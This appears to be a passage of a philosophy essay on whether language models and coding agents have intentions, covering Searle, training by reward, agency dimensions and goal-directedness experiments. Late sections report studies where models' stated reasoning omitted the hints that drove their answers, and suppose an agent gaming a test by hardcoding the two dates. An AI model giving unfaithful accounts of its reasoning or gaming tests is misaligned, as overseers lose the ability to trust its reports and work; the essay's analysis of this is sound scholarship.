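Keshet finds some of that support in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to others, recognising them only by their shapes. With practice, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding or intentionality.

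Critics reply that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a cell divides but the person containing it does not. Searle also finds it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could understand Chinese together, and much of his case depends on the reader sharing that reaction.

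Other critics would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that the camera would only send him more symbols. Keshet argues that models trained on images or sound are still poorly connected to the world, since they often rely on patterns in text rather than on the images or sound they receive. Engineers could correct that flaw, but Searle's objection would apply however well models used their inputs.

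Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that we are thinking machines, and that Martians made of different stuff might have intentionality too. In his view, intentionality depends on whether a system has causal powers like those of a brain. His argument therefore shows at most that running a program does not guarantee intentionality. To conclude that a particular computer lacks it, we also need to know which causal powers matter, and Searle leaves that to future research.

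### Brains, sampling and training

Keshet's argument relies on a description of how transformers work. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 as its next token, a sampling procedure picks one at random in those proportions, so the same question can receive different answers. Keshet is right that this is not choosing, for the same reason that O'Brien's computer does not control its behaviour by suppressing a desire 80% of the time. But engineers can remove the randomness without changing the network, by having the procedure always take the most probable token.

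Keshet also writes that "probabilistic input-output mappings" fully characterise a model's operation. In principle, we could describe a person this way too, by listing the probability of every movement given everything their senses had received. Searle accepts that he himself instantiates any number of computer programs. Keshet could reply that such a list would leave out what a person's thoughts mean to that person. But he would then have to show that a list describing a model leaves out nothing of this kind, and he cannot show that from the mapping alone.

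His account of training is also incomplete. He describes a model that learns to predict the next token in human text, always receives the correct earlier tokens, and never samples during training. Developers begin this way, but as Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hot Mess of AI*, they also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, a model produces its own attempts and receives a reward that can depend on the result.

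An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 90% of programmers repair a certain fault with patch A and 10% with patch B, but only B works. Let q be the probability that a model gives to A. Training on the programmers' text minimises the average penalty

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.9, so the model learns to copy the popular mistake. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 whenever its patch works, its average reward is 1 − q, which is highest at q = 0. Keshet says that the training objective reflects statistical regularities in language, not truth. The second objective depends on whether the code works.

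Evolution and learning shaped our own mental states, so a history of selection by results is at least one natural place to look for what makes a state about something. Reinforcement gives a model such a history, though this does not prove that the model's states mean anything to it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of this "teleosemantic" theory, and of theories that explain representation by information, causes or structure. If they are right, Keshet needs to reject all four kinds of theory or explain which further condition the models fail.

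### What a chatbot wants

Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They first defend the idea that language models resemble printing presses, which pass on content that people created. Even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human writing. This idea is harder to defend when a model seems to use a name to refer to something that nobody has referred to before. Attributing an intention to the model would explain this easily, since people who coin a name intend to refer to something with it.

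Lederman has also written with Simon Goldstein about what ChatGPT wants, from an interpretationist point of view. They compare possible desires by how well they predict what the system does. One candidate is a desire to predict text accurately. In human writing, a question may be followed by an insult, a joke or another question, but a chatbot usually tries to answer it. For a chatbot trained with rewards for helpful answers, "it wants to help the user" will often predict the next message better than "it wants to continue the text as a person would". Neither hypothesis fits every case, and a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request seems to have some other aim as well.

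Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but does not show that the beliefs are meaningful to the system. Dennett would reject this contrast because he thinks a belief is a real pattern that the intentional stance picks out, and that having a belief requires nothing more. Keshet and Dennett can therefore agree about everything a chatbot would do and still disagree about whether it believes anything.

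Functionalists defend machine minds differently. They identify mental states by their causes and effects, including their effects on other inner states, so a silicon system could have beliefs if it had the right organisation. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful. This counts against behaviourism, but functionalists already agree that matching behaviour is not enough, which is why Block's lookup table does not refute them. Keshet adds that even the right inner organisation would not suffice without intrinsic significance. This contradicts functionalism directly, and it needs an argument like Searle's to support it.

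He also discusses models that write good moral arguments. A model may produce an argument that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without having to reconcile the two. This is his most convincing example, because a commitment has to last beyond the moment. But people contradict themselves too, and the test would be how they or the model respond when somebody points out the contradiction. An agent that stores its commitments in a file and corrects its later work to match them would meet more of Keshet's demand than the chatbot he describes, though he would still ask whether the commitments were its own.

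### Agency through rewards, and agency by degrees

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, a system learns to match correct answers supplied with the examples. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to inputs, but Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, its usefulness for bringing about a better situation later. For example, a chess program that learns from winning and losing can learn to sacrifice a bishop because doing so leads to checkmate ten moves later.

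If Butlin is right, two networks of the same size and design could differ in agency because of how they learned, and counting their parts would not reveal the difference. Butlin's view also implies that developers could turn a text predictor into an agent by training it further, without adding any parts.

In a later paper, Butlin argued that model-based systems act for reasons, because they choose actions by the value of the results they predict. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that the brain also calculates outcomes when it controls our muscles, and that these calculations, which we cannot reflect on, are not our reasons. Dung proposes that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether simpler systems could qualify in another way, and does not require consciousness.

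Acting for reasons is one of five dimensions along which Dung thinks agency varies. He calls it "intentionality", though he doesn't mean aboutness. The table compares his assessments of a plain chatbot with what his definitions suggest for a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run software.

| Dimension | Plain chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | At least minimal | Clear within a task |
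| Autonomy | Starts only when prompted | Needs a request, then continues alone |
| Efficacy | None; it only supplies text | Changes files and runs programs |
| Planning | Limited if nothing carries over between conversations | Many steps that depend on one another |
| Acting for reasons | Requires beliefs and reflection on reasons | The same requirement |

The tools greatly increase efficacy but do not affect the last row. Similarly, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has very little efficacy on Dung's account but forms intentions like anyone else. Having more agency in Dung's sense therefore does not necessarily mean having a better claim to act on purpose.

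*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also recommends thinking of agency in several dimensions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, instead propose a threshold under which a system is an agent only if its history, its adaptive repertoire and its surroundings always influence its actions and goals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence while people set its objectives. The term is useful because it lets us describe what a coding agent does before we decide whether it intends anything.

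### How fully models pursue a goal

Performance is a poor measure of goal-directedness, because a system may try hard and fail. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For example, a model scores 1.5/2 = 0.75 if its block towers average 16.5 cm, random towers average 15 cm, and the model could average 17 cm by using its abilities fully.

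In one task, the models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. For a 10 cm block, one measurement is typically off by about 1 cm, while the average of four is off by about 0.5 cm. Everitt and colleagues also tested each model's measuring separately, so they could estimate how well it would build if it measured as carefully as it could.

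All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The tests date from March and April 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested, but the distinction between having an ability and using it still matters for newer ones.

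A low score does not show a lack of intention. Somebody who washes the dishes carelessly still washes them on purpose. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught the models to finish quickly or keep their output short, in which case they were trading one aim against another.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text maps of grids and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids (seven squares wide) and 78.7% on the largest (fifteen squares wide). Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not relying on particular layouts.

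A useless object could still distract the model. In some grids it had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves led towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. This behaviour recalls the wasp that inspects its burrow again, although the model usually went straight to the goal.

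Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs used to look for information in a network's internal activity, to find out what the model had encoded about each grid. The best probe identified about 70–75% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the map that the probe recovered. The model may have moved sensibly according to a slightly wrong map of the grid, much as Davidson's man tips out his coffee because he believes it is tea.

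These results call for caution. With only four possible moves, some of these matches will be luck. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the recovered maps, compared with about 87% on the real grids, so the maps predicted its moves less well. If the maps captured the model's beliefs perfectly, we would expect them to predict its moves better than the grids do. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the maps' figure above the grids', but it also made a match easier to get.

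### Stated reasons and inner causes

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them all several times. It used the single measurements anyway and built poor towers, so its stated reasoning did not control what it did next. When a model's reasoning and answer agree, we still have to find out whether the reasoning caused the answer. Davidson's challenge about reasons and causes raises the same problem for people, but researchers can rerun a model with one thing changed.

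In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations gave other reasons for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

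These experiments show that stated reasons can be incomplete, but not that they never matter. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer, by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. The answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. People also misreport their motives for things they do intentionally, as Davidson's poisoner shows. A false explanation therefore does not rule out intention, but because explanations can be false, we cannot settle what a model intended by asking it.

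Changing a model's inner states gives better evidence. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. The network's activity encoded the positions of the discs. When the researchers altered this activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The encoded positions therefore helped determine the predictions.

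Arghal and colleagues had less success with GPT-OSS-20B. They copied in activity from a run where the goal or the model's position differed. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, at the tokens that described the grid or those just before the move. Changing a single layer where the probes had found the map had no effect. The probes showed that the information was present, but not that the model used it at that point.

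An inner map is at most a belief, and an intention plays a different role. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common method in which researchers list the functions of a mental state and look for an inner state that performs them. For an intention, the list could come from Bratman's theory and include stability and the exclusion of conflicting plans. Finding such a state would support a causal explanation of the model's behavior, and altering it should then change the model's goal without changing its beliefs.

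### What a general agent must contain

Some inner complexity may be unavoidable in capable agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.

The proof recovers that model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and that the agent will press it 100 times. We let the agent choose between two goals, that the door opens more than k times or that it opens at most k times. An agent that always picks the likelier goal will choose "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards. From this switch, we can infer that the probability is about 0.7. By offering similar choices about other actions, we can recover the probabilities that govern the whole environment.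 A less reliable agent gives a less accurate estimate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to more general conditions.

This theorem is the best formal support for the claim that agency requires cognitive complexity. The more varied an environment is, the more information a general agent must hold about it, so no very simple system can be a general agent. But intentional action doesn't require generality. O'Brien's cat can stalk a pigeon on purpose even though it is bad at almost every other task.

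The theorem also implies little about how the agent holds its information. Because the proof recovers the model from choices alone, a huge lookup table that made the same choices would "contain" a world model too. Block and McDermott disagree about whether such a table believes anything, and the theorem doesn't settle their disagreement.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a system pursues a goal that its designers did not want, we would expect its mistakes to point in one direction. Hägele and colleagues tested this by running models on the same question at least 30 times and dividing the error in two:

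error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much results differ between runs. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose four tests check a software repair. One model always passes the same three and fails the fourth. Its error is 0.25, all from bias, so its incoherence (variance divided by error) is 0. Another model passes each test 75% of the time, with no pattern. Its bias² is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. These add up to the same error of 0.25, but its incoherence is 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75.

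On science questions, software tasks and safety questions, incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the problems does not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

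Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail through erratic accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They exclude cases where developers reward the wrong thing, and expect bias to dominate there. Their measure of coherence, which compares bias with variance, also doesn't show whether a system acts intentionally. A beginner at darts has high variance and little bias but still aims every throw, while a thermostat that is always two degrees off is perfectly coherent and intends nothing.

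In a further experiment, networks were trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistency), so they improved more quickly at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably. This result is a reason not to treat unpredictable output as a sign that a system has a purpose or that it lacks one.

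### A coding agent repairs a failing test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The test checks a function that counts the days between two dates. The function returns 365 instead of 366 for 1 February 2024 to 1 February 2025. The agent runs the test, reads the error, opens the file and finds that the function ignores leap years. It changes one line and runs the test again, and this time the test passes.

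Neither the complexity of the output nor the amount of processing helps distinguish an agent from a complex mechanism. A one-line code repair takes far fewer bits to describe than a page of random characters. Producing the repair takes an enormous amount of calculation, but a transformer does about as much for each token of nonsense as for each token of a working repair.

The causal route is more informative. If the agent's reading of the error controls the repair, then an error about months should lead to a different change. Researchers could also alter the inner state that seems to represent the leap-year fault and see whether the edit changes to match. The causation could still be deviant. An agent might form a plan to delete the faulty line, and the text of the plan might happen to crash the editor, which then deletes that line. The plan would have caused the planned result, as the climber's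 intention caused his hand to open, but the agent would not have carried out the plan.

To test flexibility, we could undo the agent's change and see whether it notices and finds another way. A better test is modelled on experiments in which psychologists make a reward undesirable and see whether an animal keeps working for it. Halfway through the repair, the user could tell the agent that the contract defines every year as 365 days, so the test it is trying to pass is wrong. If the agent then leaves the function alone and proposes correcting the test, it is responding to the purpose of the repair. If it keeps trying to make the test pass, it has a narrower goal, or only a habit.

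Describing an agent by its goal can save a lot of information. If the agent takes 20 steps and could plausibly issue any of 16 commands at each, listing its choices takes 20 × log₂ 16 = 80 bits. If knowing the goal narrows each choice to two commands, the list takes only 20 bits, so the saving is 60 bits minus the length of the goal's description. But the goals "make the test pass" and "count the days correctly" predict the same honest repair. They predict different behavior if the agent can cheat, for instance by having the function return 366 whenever it receives exactly those two dates, which would be a one-entry version of Block's lookup table.

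A much simpler program helps show which criteria distinguish an agent from a complex mechanism. It makes random changes to the file, undoes those that fail, and stops when the test passes.

| Criterion | Coding agent | Random-edit program |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the final change | Low | Low, if it finds the same line |
| Amount of inner processing | Very high | Low for each edit |
| The error message guides the repair | Apparently; intervention could confirm it | No |
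| Tries again after failure | Yes | Yes, blindly |
| Drops the goal for a good reason | Possible, and easy to test | No |
| A goal helps to predict the behaviour | Both the steps and the result | Only the result |
| Keshet's intrinsic intentionality | No | No |

The criteria all give the same result for the random-edit program, which reaches a goal and persists but need not be credited with understanding the fault. They give different results for the coding agent. An interpretationist can already attribute an intention to it if that explains its behaviour well. A causal theorist should wait for evidence that the right inner state guided the edit. Dung would also ask whether the agent can examine and revise its reasons, which the message about the contract begins to test.

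As with Davidson's light switch, whether the agent acted intentionally depends on how its action is described. Suppose the repair also breaks a billing report that relied on the old figure. If the agent acts intentionally at all, it corrected the function intentionally, but it did not intentionally break the report unless it took the report into account. An investigator could check whether the agent had opened the billing code, and whether it would have made the same change if it had known the report would break.

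Keshet would remain unconvinced even if all these experiments succeeded. He could grant that an inner state represents the fault in some functional sense, guides the repair and changes when the agent is given a good reason, and still deny that the state means anything to the agent. But because he bases his conclusion that transformers lack such meaning on how they work, he needs to explain what a mechanism would have to do differently to have it. Searle answers that it would need the causal powers of a brain, but until somebody identifies those powers, no test on a coding agent can show whether it has them.
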